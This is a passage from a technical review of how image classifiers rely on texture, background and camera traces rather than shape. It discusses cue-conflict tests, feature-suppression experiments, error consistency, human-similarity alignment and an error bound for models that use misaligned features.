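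The networks may rely on texture partly because fine detail is often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers report that a network limited by design to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline, had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. The architecture doesn't make this reliance inevitable, since a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images relied mostly on shape.

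### How training images affect the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. They trained networks directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. The cleanest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. The networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

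The researchers then studied augmentation, the random alteration of training images to give a network more variety. The usual ImageNet method crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop cuts through the object's outline but leaves its texture intact, which makes shape the less reliable cue during training. When they always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

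Changes that disturb colour and fine detail had a larger effect when combined. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
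| More frequent alterations, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Architecture mattered much less. Replacing convolution in ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism behind transformers, lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

In the table, shape bias and the ability to classify images without texture do not rise together. Colour distortion produced most of the improvement on sketches, while the change in the last row raised shape bias by 13.5 points but did not improve accuracy on sketches. Researchers disagree about whether shape bias predicts robustness more generally, a question discussed under the failures of suppression.

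A network's decisions also reflect only part of what it has learned. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's hidden layers to identify the shape in images with conflicting shape and texture. It was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for texture, even though AlexNet itself based most of its decisions on texture. Shape information became weaker in the network's last layers.

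### Objections to the cue-conflict test

All these shape-bias figures come from tests with the cue-conflict images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the images and the procedure pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

They point out that the supposed textures contain more than texture. A texture image for "chair" or "clock" may consist of many chairs or clocks side by side, and style transfer carries over pieces of their outlines as well as their colours. A network that answers "clock" may therefore have recognised parts of clocks. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this and counted a crowd of bottles as a texture because its statistics are much the same across the picture. But by that definition, a preference for "texture" includes a preference for small shapes.

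Style transfer also applies texture to the whole image, including the background, whereas the shape appears only once. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so they can collect evidence for the texture class from a larger area. A network with no bias toward texture might therefore still predict the texture class.

The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so someone unsure whether to call a picture a cat or an elephant may have looked for the icon with the most similar shape.

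These objections seem to me stronger against the exact figures than against the comparisons between networks. Every network saw the same images, so an excess of texture in them cannot explain why one network has a shape bias of 20% and another, trained with different augmentation, has 62%. The objections do undermine the meaning of the 50% mark, since a network below it need not rely more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with words in an experiment of their own, but it had no conflicting images, so we can't use it to determine how much the icons contributed to the 95.9%.

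### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring feature reliance instead, which means weakening one kind of cue and seeing how much accuracy is lost. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To weaken large-scale shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To weaken local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
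- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose a category from a list or pressed a button marked "not clear". The results are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, so a value of 1 means no loss.

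| Observer | Large-scale shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
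| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the researchers removed much of the texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shape. They conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept in the local-shape test. It did not help every design, since EfficientNet kept only 24%.

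The comparison between texture and shape is uneven because the shape alteration was stronger. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter would presumably have lowered the network's accuracy more. Matching the two alterations is difficult because filters that remove more texture also damage edges. Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture but only 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter.

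Comparing people and networks on the same altered images avoids this problem, and the results partly support the older claim. When texture was weakened, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore depended on texture much more than people did, although it depended even more on local shape.

The number of classes matters too. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average relative accuracy per class was 0.62 with texture weakened and 0.24 with local shape weakened. Telling apart 1,000 classes, many of them similar, probably requires more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which people might also describe by their pattern.

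CLIP came closest to people in the two shape tests and the texture test. With colour removed, EfficientNet kept slightly more of its accuracy than CLIP (0.987 against 0.984). Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions directs a model towards the meaning of a picture and away from low-level detail. This may explain CLIP's results, but CLIP was also trained on different images from the other models, and DeiT, which learned without captions, came close to it on local shape. CLIP's similarity to people in these tests does not imply that it uses the background as they do, given how its accuracy fell in the tests by Bersch and colleagues.

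Burgert and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their tests. Shape, texture and colour overlap, so an alteration can reduce one of them but never remove it cleanly. Shuffling creates artificial block edges and filtering makes images unnaturally smooth, and either could disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the cue being tested. Some pretrained models may have an advantage because their training images were altered in ways that resembled the test, for example by blanking out patches. Showing people images briefly and offering 16 possible answers does not capture everything people do when they look at a picture.

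### Preference and reliance are different quantities

A network can rely more on texture than shape when the two conflict and still classify images accurately without texture. Suppose a network gives a class 2 points for a matching shape and 3 for a matching texture, then picks the class with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant". The network picks the texture's class in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. If we remove the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, the network loses no accuracy, because "cat" still has 2 points and no other class has any.

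Conversely, a network can have a shape bias of 100% on conflicting images and still rely on texture for another task. If shape is now worth 3 points and texture 2, shape wins every conflict between a cat and an elephant. But two dog breeds with the same outline both get the 3 points for shape, so the network can only tell them apart by their coats and has to guess the breed without texture.

ResNet-50's shape bias of 22% and its relative accuracy of 0.795 therefore don't contradict each other. Which is more useful depends on the new domain. Relative accuracy, which measures reliance, is the better guide for sketches, because texture is mostly missing from them. Shape bias, which measures preference, matters more when a cue is present but misleading, as with a waterbird photographed on land.

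Pasting an object onto the background of another class makes the background conflict with the object. Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto plain black, plain white and random noise, which removes the helpful background without adding a misleading one. Representative models still lost about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, although some of that loss may come from the cutting and pasting.

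### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test in other fields, training a separate ResNet-50 on each dataset. Their five medical datasets covered blood cells, tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Shuffling the image lowered accuracy less on these datasets than on everyday photographs. Removing colour lowered accuracy on most of them, but not on the X-rays, which are already greyscale. Weakening texture had a moderate effect on tissue and blood cells but little on retinas and skin.

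Weakening texture substantially reduced classifier performance on each of five sets of aerial and satellite images, and removing colour also reduced it. This is to be expected, because classes such as fields and residential areas have no characteristic outline, and people would also recognise them from above by their pattern.

Suppressing texture to make a satellite classifier more robust would remove a core feature. Suppressing colour in images of stained tissue would do the same, because the stain carries diagnostic information. The test measures how much a model uses a cue. To determine whether the cue is misaligned, someone who knows the field has to decide whether a person would use it too.

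### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that, unlike backgrounds and textures, people generally cannot see. These cues are faint traces that a camera and its software leave in the pixels. They depend on factors such as the exposure time, the camera model and the strength of JPEG compression (the usual method for making image files smaller).

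Such traces can predict the label because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, pictures about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of weddings and of eyewear differ in aperture.

To test whether networks learn from this, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images using 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting and gave the rest a random one. As that share rose, a ResNet-50 trained on the images became worse at classifying the original test photographs and better at classifying test images with the same link between class and compression, as expected if it used compression as a shortcut. Weak links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

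The researchers also measured how far the traces interfere with recognition. They classified each test image by finding the training images that the network represented most similarly. In one condition, training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression setting, and those of all other classes had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. A network unaffected by compression would score the same in both conditions. The gap between the two scores grew as the link between class and compression became stronger. Networks trained with a strong link also encoded more information about resizing and camera make, although the experiment varied only compression.

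The natural correlations are weaker than most of the artificial ones. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks pretrained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but they were also trained somewhat differently. Better evidence comes from three equally large subsets of LAION, which the researchers selected to have weak, natural or strong links between camera settings and topic. Models trained on the subset with strong links showed the most interference and recognised objects least well.

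This adds another possible explanation for the camera-trap results. The traps at different locations included different types of camera, some with infrared flash and some with white flash. Cropping a picture to the animal removes most of the scenery, but traces of the camera remain in the animal's pixels.

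## Measuring agreement between models and people

To measure shape bias or feature reliance, researchers must first pick a cue, such as texture. They can compare a network with people without picking one. To do this, they record which images each misclassifies, which parts of an image each uses, or which images each treats as alike, and then calculate how closely the records match. A network that recognised objects by the same features as people should match them closely on all three measures. But a network can also do so while using features that people would not.

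### Errors on the same images

Two observers who are both right 90% of the time may fail on entirely different images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore compare observers image by image. A person and a network classify the same images, and the researcher notes only whether each answer is right. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong.

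Much of this agreement is uninformative, because two accurate observers will both be right about most images. If observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ made their errors independently, we would expect them to agree on a share of

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency measures the agreement beyond this level:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

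The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare raters. It is 1 when both observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 when their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less.

Suppose a person classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a network 80. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the observed agreement is 0.80, then $\kappa = 0.06 / 0.26$, or about 0.23. Both misclassify five of the images, compared with the two expected from independent errors.

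This $\kappa$ could not reach 1 even if the network failed on every image that the person got wrong. The network fails on 20 images and the person on only ten, so they must disagree about at least ten, which limits $\kappa$ to 0.62. If the network's accuracy were 50%, the limit would be 0.20. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that $\kappa$ is therefore easy to interpret only when the two accuracies are similar. When they are equal, a $\kappa$ of 0.23 is what we would get if one observer copied the other's result on 23% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

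The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it an elephant, that counts as agreement. Two observers may also fail on the same picture because it is dark or its label is wrong, and still use different cues on all the others. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

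### Networks err like one another

For their first comparison, Geirhos and colleagues reused people's answers to the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. They compared these with the answers of sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and of CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers modelled on the primate visual system.

| Pair of observers, cue-conflict images | Error consistency |
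|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was then the leading model on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain. Yet its errors resembled people's hardly more than would be expected by chance, and they closely resembled those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Pairs of networks generally agreed more than pairs of people did, even when the networks differed in depth and design.

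*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) suggests that networks trained on similar pictures fail on the same images because they learn the same shortcuts. If so, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet should agree less with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images than with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The paper reports evidence for this prediction.

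The errors of more accurate ImageNet networks were more like people's on silhouettes, but not on the cue-conflict images or line drawings. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the errors of more accurate networks were less like people's, but that comparison used only two people, and accuracy was around 96%, which left few errors to compare.

### Larger training sets

The 2021 study was much larger. Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and tested 52 models whose training sets ranged from about one million to about one billion images. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. (People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.)

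More accurate models made more human-like errors on only five of the seventeen image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images). On these five, training on more images improved both accuracy and agreement with people's errors. On sketches, a few models agreed more with people than with standard networks, including CLIP (trained on 400 million captioned images) and SWSL (trained on 940 million images). On the other twelve sets, which included noise, rotation and reduced contrast, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

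The limits on $\kappa$ may account for part of this split, even if the features that the models use did not change. On the five sets, people were more accurate than the models, so a model that improved moved closer to human accuracy, which raised the highest $\kappa$ it could reach. On the twelve sets, the models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement widened the gap and lowered that maximum.

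More training data did not reliably produce human-like errors either. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP came closest to people. To find out why, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures that CLIP had relabelled, but this did not make it more robust. Training a ResNet-50 with CLIP's objective gave poor results on the altered images. They concluded that the objective helps only with the right architecture.

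Klein and colleagues later checked how much chance could have affected these scores. They resampled the recorded answers 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores each time. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, and CLIP still came first. But every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Brain-Score had the same problem, and any of its top ten models except CLIP could have been second.

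With 400 images, the confidence interval for agreement between two observers is typically about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. There is good evidence of a broad gap between people and the 52 models, all from 2021 or earlier, but not of small differences between models. The gap may have changed in newer models.

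### Maps of important regions

Error consistency shows that an observer failed but not what the observer was looking at. To compare the regions that people and networks use, researchers first need a human importance map. They can ask people to paint over the parts of a picture that identify the object, or to uncover a hidden picture bit by bit until they recognise it. Averaging the results over several people gives each location a score.

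The corresponding map for a network often comes from gradients. If $s$ is the network's score for the chosen class and $x_u$ is the brightness of pixel $u$, the importance of that pixel is

$$M_u = \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_u} \right|$$

which measures how much the score would change after a tiny change in the pixel. Another method covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. The researcher brings both maps to the same resolution, ranks the locations in each by importance, and calculates the rank correlation

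$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of locations and $d_i$ is the difference between location $i$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

The correlation between a network's ranking and people's can be positive even when the network relies on the background. Suppose people rank the regions of a waterbird photograph as head, wing, tail, water, sky, and a network ranks them as water, head, wing, tail, sky. The water moves up three places and the three parts of the bird each move down one, so the squared rank differences add up to 12 and $\rho = 1 - 72/120 = 0.4$. This correlation is moderately high, even though the network's top-ranked region is one that people would ignore.

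Photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Any two maps that favour the centre will correlate, even if neither has much to do with the picture itself. Comparing the network's map with a human map of a different photograph shows how much of the agreement comes from this habit. How much agreement can reasonably be expected is estimated by comparing different people's maps of the same photograph.

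Even a map that matches the human one perfectly shows only where the evidence is. In an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, the shape and the texture occupy the same pixels, so we cannot tell from a map that highlights the animal which of the two the network used.

The network's map may also fail to show what the network relies on. For example, a classifier might give "sea turtle" one point for the shell and one for blue water, but cap the total at one. When both are present, a small change to either leaves the score at the cap, so the gradient is zero for both. Covering either one alone also changes nothing, because the other still supplies the point. Maps made by taking gradients or by covering parts of the image would therefore mark the shell and the water as unimportant, although together they determine the answer.

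Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers have found some visualisation methods misleading. One check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and redraw the map the method produces. If the map barely changes, it may be tracing edges in the picture, and it can't be a reliable guide to what the network learned. Some methods train a network to match human maps, and developers who use them face the same uncertainty about what the network's maps measure.

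Showing observers only part of a picture avoids the need for importance maps, but the results can depend on how the parts are chosen. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ullman and three co-authors shrank or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average. For machine vision algorithms, the drop on the same crops was only 0.14, which Ullman's team took as a sign that people use features the algorithms lack. But the team had chosen the crops at the point where people failed. On crops chosen at the point where a machine failed, a neural network had a moderately large drop and people had a small one. The choice of crops may therefore explain much of the original difference.

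### Picking the odd one out

People can also judge which things seem alike, whether or not they make errors. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picks the one that differs most from the others. The choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million such choices, which other researchers had collected from 5,301 people for THINGS, a picture set covering 1,854 kinds of object.

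The researchers infer a network's odd one out from one of its last layers, which represents each picture as a list of numbers. They compare two pictures' lists with the formula Bersch and colleagues used for class weights, but don't subtract the result from 1, so lists that point the same way score 1. If the cat and dog score 0.8 while the candelabra scores 0.2 with the cat and 0.1 with the dog, the candelabra is the network's odd one out. The network's accuracy is the share of triplets for which its choice matches the human one. Guessing gives 33%. The highest achievable accuracy is about 67%, because people disagree about triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

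Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed with people hardly any better on this task, and the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.099. The number of parameters made no difference, and the architecture made very little. The training objective mattered more, since ResNet-50 models trained with different objectives differed substantially in their agreement with people. Models trained on captioned images or on larger and more varied collections agreed better with people than models trained on ImageNet alone.

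The researchers then looked for human-like similarities that the raw representations might obscure. They fitted a matrix that stretches and mixes the numbers in a representation so that its similarities predict the human choices, and tested it on held-out objects. Agreement improved substantially, reaching 60% to 61.5% for the best models, compared with about 64% for a model built from the human choices alone. Food and animals were easy to recover, while sports equipment and objects associated with royalty were harder. Training sets of 400 million to 6.6 billion captioned images led to similar results, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that larger ones would close the gap.

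A network can agree closely with people on this task and still rely on the background. Given pictures of a whale, a sea turtle and an armchair, a network that grouped pictures by blue water would pick the armchair as the odd one out, as people would. The task also measures how a network represents pictures relative to one another, but a classifier trained on that representation may use only a small part of it.

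### Comparing 491 models

If models with more human-like similarity scores also use more human-like features, they should cope better with new domains. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this on 491 pretrained models. It compared each model's similarity scores with more than 425,000 judgments from 1,200 participants and measured alignment in three ways, including the correlation between human and model similarity scores. The models in this table were selected using that correlation. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, statues and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

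| Models | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most aligned | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five closest to average alignment | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five least aligned | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The most aligned models did best on every test, but the least aligned models did better than the moderately aligned ones. The researchers found the same U-shaped pattern in few-shot learning, in which a model learns new classes from a few labelled examples. They tested this with 1 to 80 examples per class from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

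Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U shape from information theory. In their account, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to A than to B?", and the learner interprets the answers using its own similarities. If teacher and learner disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such questions, one answer carries at most

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon) \log_2 (1 - \varepsilon)$$

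bits of information. This is 0.53 when they disagree on 10% of the questions and zero when they disagree on half. At 90% it is 0.53 again, because a learner who knows that most answers are reversed can simply flip them.

The theory does not quite match the experiment, though. The theoretical minimum is where model and person agree on half the questions, which is chance, whereas "medium" in the experiment means the average of the 491 models. The theory could explain the good results of the least aligned models only if they agreed with people less often than chance and corrected for it, which seems unlikely for networks trained on human labels.

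Differences between model families may be a simpler explanation for the U shape. All BEiT models had very low alignment and did well at few-shot learning, while nearly all MobileNets had low to medium alignment and did badly. A few such families could produce a U shape even if alignment had no effect.

The same difficulty affects the link between alignment and robustness. The researchers corrected for ImageNet accuracy, which rules out the simplest alternative, that better classifiers are both more aligned and more robust. But they also observed that two training methods raised both alignment and few-shot performance: pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, and distillation, in which a network learns from another's outputs. Either method could also raise robustness directly. The statistical links are also weak. On the two sets of sketches and renditions, the correlation between accuracy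 and a model's squared distance from average alignment was between 0.16 and 0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation between models.

Other results suggest that a network can behave like people in one way without being robust. In 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, brought the network's shape bias closer to people's. But stronger adversarial training made the network worse at handling noise and other random damage, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%.

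### Changing alignment by training

Testing whether alignment causes robustness requires changing alignment and measuring the effect on robustness. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports an early difficulty with changing alignment. In preliminary experiments, representations closer to human judgments could be less useful for other tasks.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a method called AligNet. They began with a teacher, a large model trained on captioned images, and adjusted its similarities between images to match the human choices in THINGS, including how uncertain people were about each triplet. They then used the teacher to sort the ImageNet training pictures into clusters, and formed new triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one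 from another. They used the teacher to label these triplets, which gave them far more data than they could have collected from people.

Finally, they trained various student networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments. For each triplet $s$, the similarities give a probability for each of the three possible pairs to be the closest. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{s=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_s^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_s^{\text{student}}\big) + \lambda \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert^2$$

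where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The second term keeps the student's parameters $\theta$ close to their pretrained values $\theta^*$, so that the network does not lose the fine distinctions it has already learned.

Alignment training greatly increased the networks' agreement with people. In a new odd-one-out test with 473 people, the original networks did worst on triplets containing three broadly different kinds of thing. The networks' accuracy on these triplets was between 36% and 57% before the training and between 66% and 69% after it. A single person matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that process both text and images, did about as well as the better original networks and clearly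 worse than the aligned ones.

Before training, one network's representations placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of misaligned features, namely similar texture, colour or background. After training, the network placed lizards near other animals.

Alignment also improved robustness. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's representation before and after alignment. With one labelled example per class, alignment helped in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also helped every network on the four BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test images of a class come from different subgroups, as if a model were trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for all the networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

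This is better evidence for a causal effect than a correlation across existing models, because the same networks improved after the researchers changed them. But the students learned both from people and from their teacher, a large model trained on captions. Learning from such a model might make a network more robust even without human judgments. Comparing the aligned students with students of the same teacher before its adjustment to human choices would separate the two influences. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned network with an unaligned one on triplets where the two disagreed, and every participant sided with the aligned network more often, but this tested judged similarity rather than robustness. BREEDS and ImageNet-A also do not isolate any one cue, so the gains could come from better-organised categories rather than from less reliance on texture or background.

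## An error bound for models that use misaligned features

Feature reliance and shape bias describe how a classifier uses a cue, but neither can be used to calculate the classifier's expected error in a new domain. Wang, Huang and colleagues derived an upper bound on that error using measurements on source images alone. Their bound adds one term, $c(\theta)$, to an existing bound from learning theory for new images from the same domain. This term counts the correct answers that could become wrong if the misaligned features changed.

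### Two labelling rules and a test

In the theory, an image $x$ is a list of features with a label $y$ of 0 or 1. Besides the classifier $\theta$, two rules assign labels. The human-aligned rule $f_h$ gives the correct label for every image in every domain. The misaligned rule $f_m$ relies on other features but agrees with $f_h$ on every image in the source domain. For example, if all source triangles are red and all source circles are blue, $f_h$ uses shape and $f_m$ uses colour.

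The active set $A(f,x)$ is the smallest set of features that a rule $f$ needs to label $x$. For a red triangle, the active set of $f_h$ contains only the shape, and that of $f_m$ only the colour. Wang and colleagues define it formally by taking, among all inputs that $f$ labels the same as $x$, the one that shares the fewest feature values with $x$. The active set is then the features whose values the two inputs share. This works for two shapes and two colours but fails for graded features. A circle in a slightly different red gets the same label from $f_m$ but shares no value with the triangle, so the formula gives an empty active set, and the argument has to rely on the definition in words instead.

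The test for reliance on misaligned features is

$$r(\theta, A(f_m,x)) = \max_{z} |\theta(z) - y|$$

where $z$ runs through the images one can make from $x$ by changing the features in $A(f_m,x)$ and leaving the others alone. If at least one change makes the classifier wrong, $r$ is 1. If none does, $r$ is 0.

The changes must not alter what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues give the example of replacing a dog's body with a dolphin's, after which even a person might no longer call the result a dog. They name two conditions, either of which prevents this. The two rules may use separate features, for example if one uses the animal and the other the background. Or the changes may stay within a range that doesn't affect $f_h$, such as moderate changes to the texture of fur.

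### The assumptions and the bound

We also need $d(\theta,f,x)$, the largest disagreement between the classifier $\theta$ and a rule $f$ over all images that share the features in $A(f,x)$ with $x$. If $d(\theta,f,x)=0$, we say that $\theta$ "follows" $f$ around $x$. For example, if $f$ is the shape rule and $x$ is a red triangle, this means that $\theta$ labels triangles of every colour "triangle".

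The bound rests on three assumptions:

- **A1.** The usual conditions for learning from a sample hold. In the simplest version, the training images are independent draws from the source domain, the number of possible classifiers is finite, and each wrong answer counts as 1.
- **A2.** For every image, $y = f_h(x)$. There is also a different rule $f_m$ with $f_m(x) = f_h(x)$ for every source image.
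- **A3.** If a classifier that doesn't give the same answer to everything is right about $x$, then $d(\theta,f_h,x)\,d(\theta,f_m,x) = 0$. In other words, it follows at least one of the two rules around that image.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training images,

$$\epsilon_t(\theta) \;\le\; \hat{\epsilon}_s(\theta) + c(\theta) + \phi$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the error in the target domain, $\hat{\epsilon}_s$ is the error on the $n$ training images, and

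$$c(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[\theta(x_i)=y_i]\; r(\theta, A(f_m,x_i))$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so $c(\theta)$ is the share of training images that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after some change to the misaligned features. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 training images right, but a new background could make it get 300 of those 950 wrong, its source error is 0.05 and its $c$ is 0.30, so its target error is at most 0.35 plus $\phi$.

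The last term allows for the luck of the sample. With a finite set $\Theta$ of possible classifiers, it is

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Theta| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Two shapes and two colours make four kinds of image and therefore 16 possible rules. With 1,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, $\phi$ is about 0.05. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters and a million training images, $\phi$ is about 3.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Tighter versions of $\phi$ exist, but for large networks the bound is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce than as a numerical guarantee. Wang and colleagues use it this way, deriving worst-case training, reweighting and side classifiers as ways to keep both $\hat{\epsilon}_s$ and $c$ small.

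### Three rules for triangles and circles

Suppose that half of the source images are red triangles and half are blue circles. The table compares three classifiers that all classify every source image correctly. The third labels an object "triangle" only if it is both triangular and red, and otherwise labels it "circle". Both target domains also have equal numbers of triangles and circles.

| Classifier | $c(\theta)$ | Target error, colour independent of shape | Target error, colours reversed |
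|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour rule | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both cues required | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The third classifier has a $c$ of 0.5 because painting a triangle blue makes it wrong, while painting a circle red does not. Without the sample-size term, each classifier's bound equals its $c$. This bound equals the true error when the colours are reversed. It is twice the true error when colour is independent of shape, because $r$ is based on the worst recolouring and an independent colour is misleading only half the time.

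On photographs, the worst case can be much further from the typical one. In the background tests by Xiao and colleagues, for example, the network recognised many objects on a random background but misclassified each of them on at least one other.

The third classifier violates A3. Around a red triangle, it doesn't follow the shape rule, because it calls a blue triangle a circle, and it doesn't follow the colour rule, because it calls a red circle a circle. Real networks probably violate A3 often, since they combine evidence from the object and its surroundings. Wang and colleagues state the assumption for "a large enough hypothesis space", but a larger set of possible classifiers contains more such mixtures.

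The bound still holds for the third classifier. Shape and colour are the only features in this example, so if a classifier departs from the shape rule around an image it gets right, it must misclassify some recolouring of that image. This is the condition for $r = 1$, and the argument doesn't use A3. That assumption matters once there is a third feature.

### From source images to a target domain

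The proof uses a stricter error, $\hat{\epsilon}_h$, which also counts a correctly classified training image as a mistake if the classifier doesn't follow $f_h$ around it. A lemma shows that $r = 1$ for each image added this way. By A3, the classifier follows $f_m$ around such an image, so changing only the other features can't make it wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that if changing the misaligned features couldn't make it wrong either, it would give the same answer for every image, which A3 rules out. (This argument omits images that differ from the original in both the misaligned features and others.) Given the lemma, the stricter error is at most $\hat{\epsilon}_s + c$.

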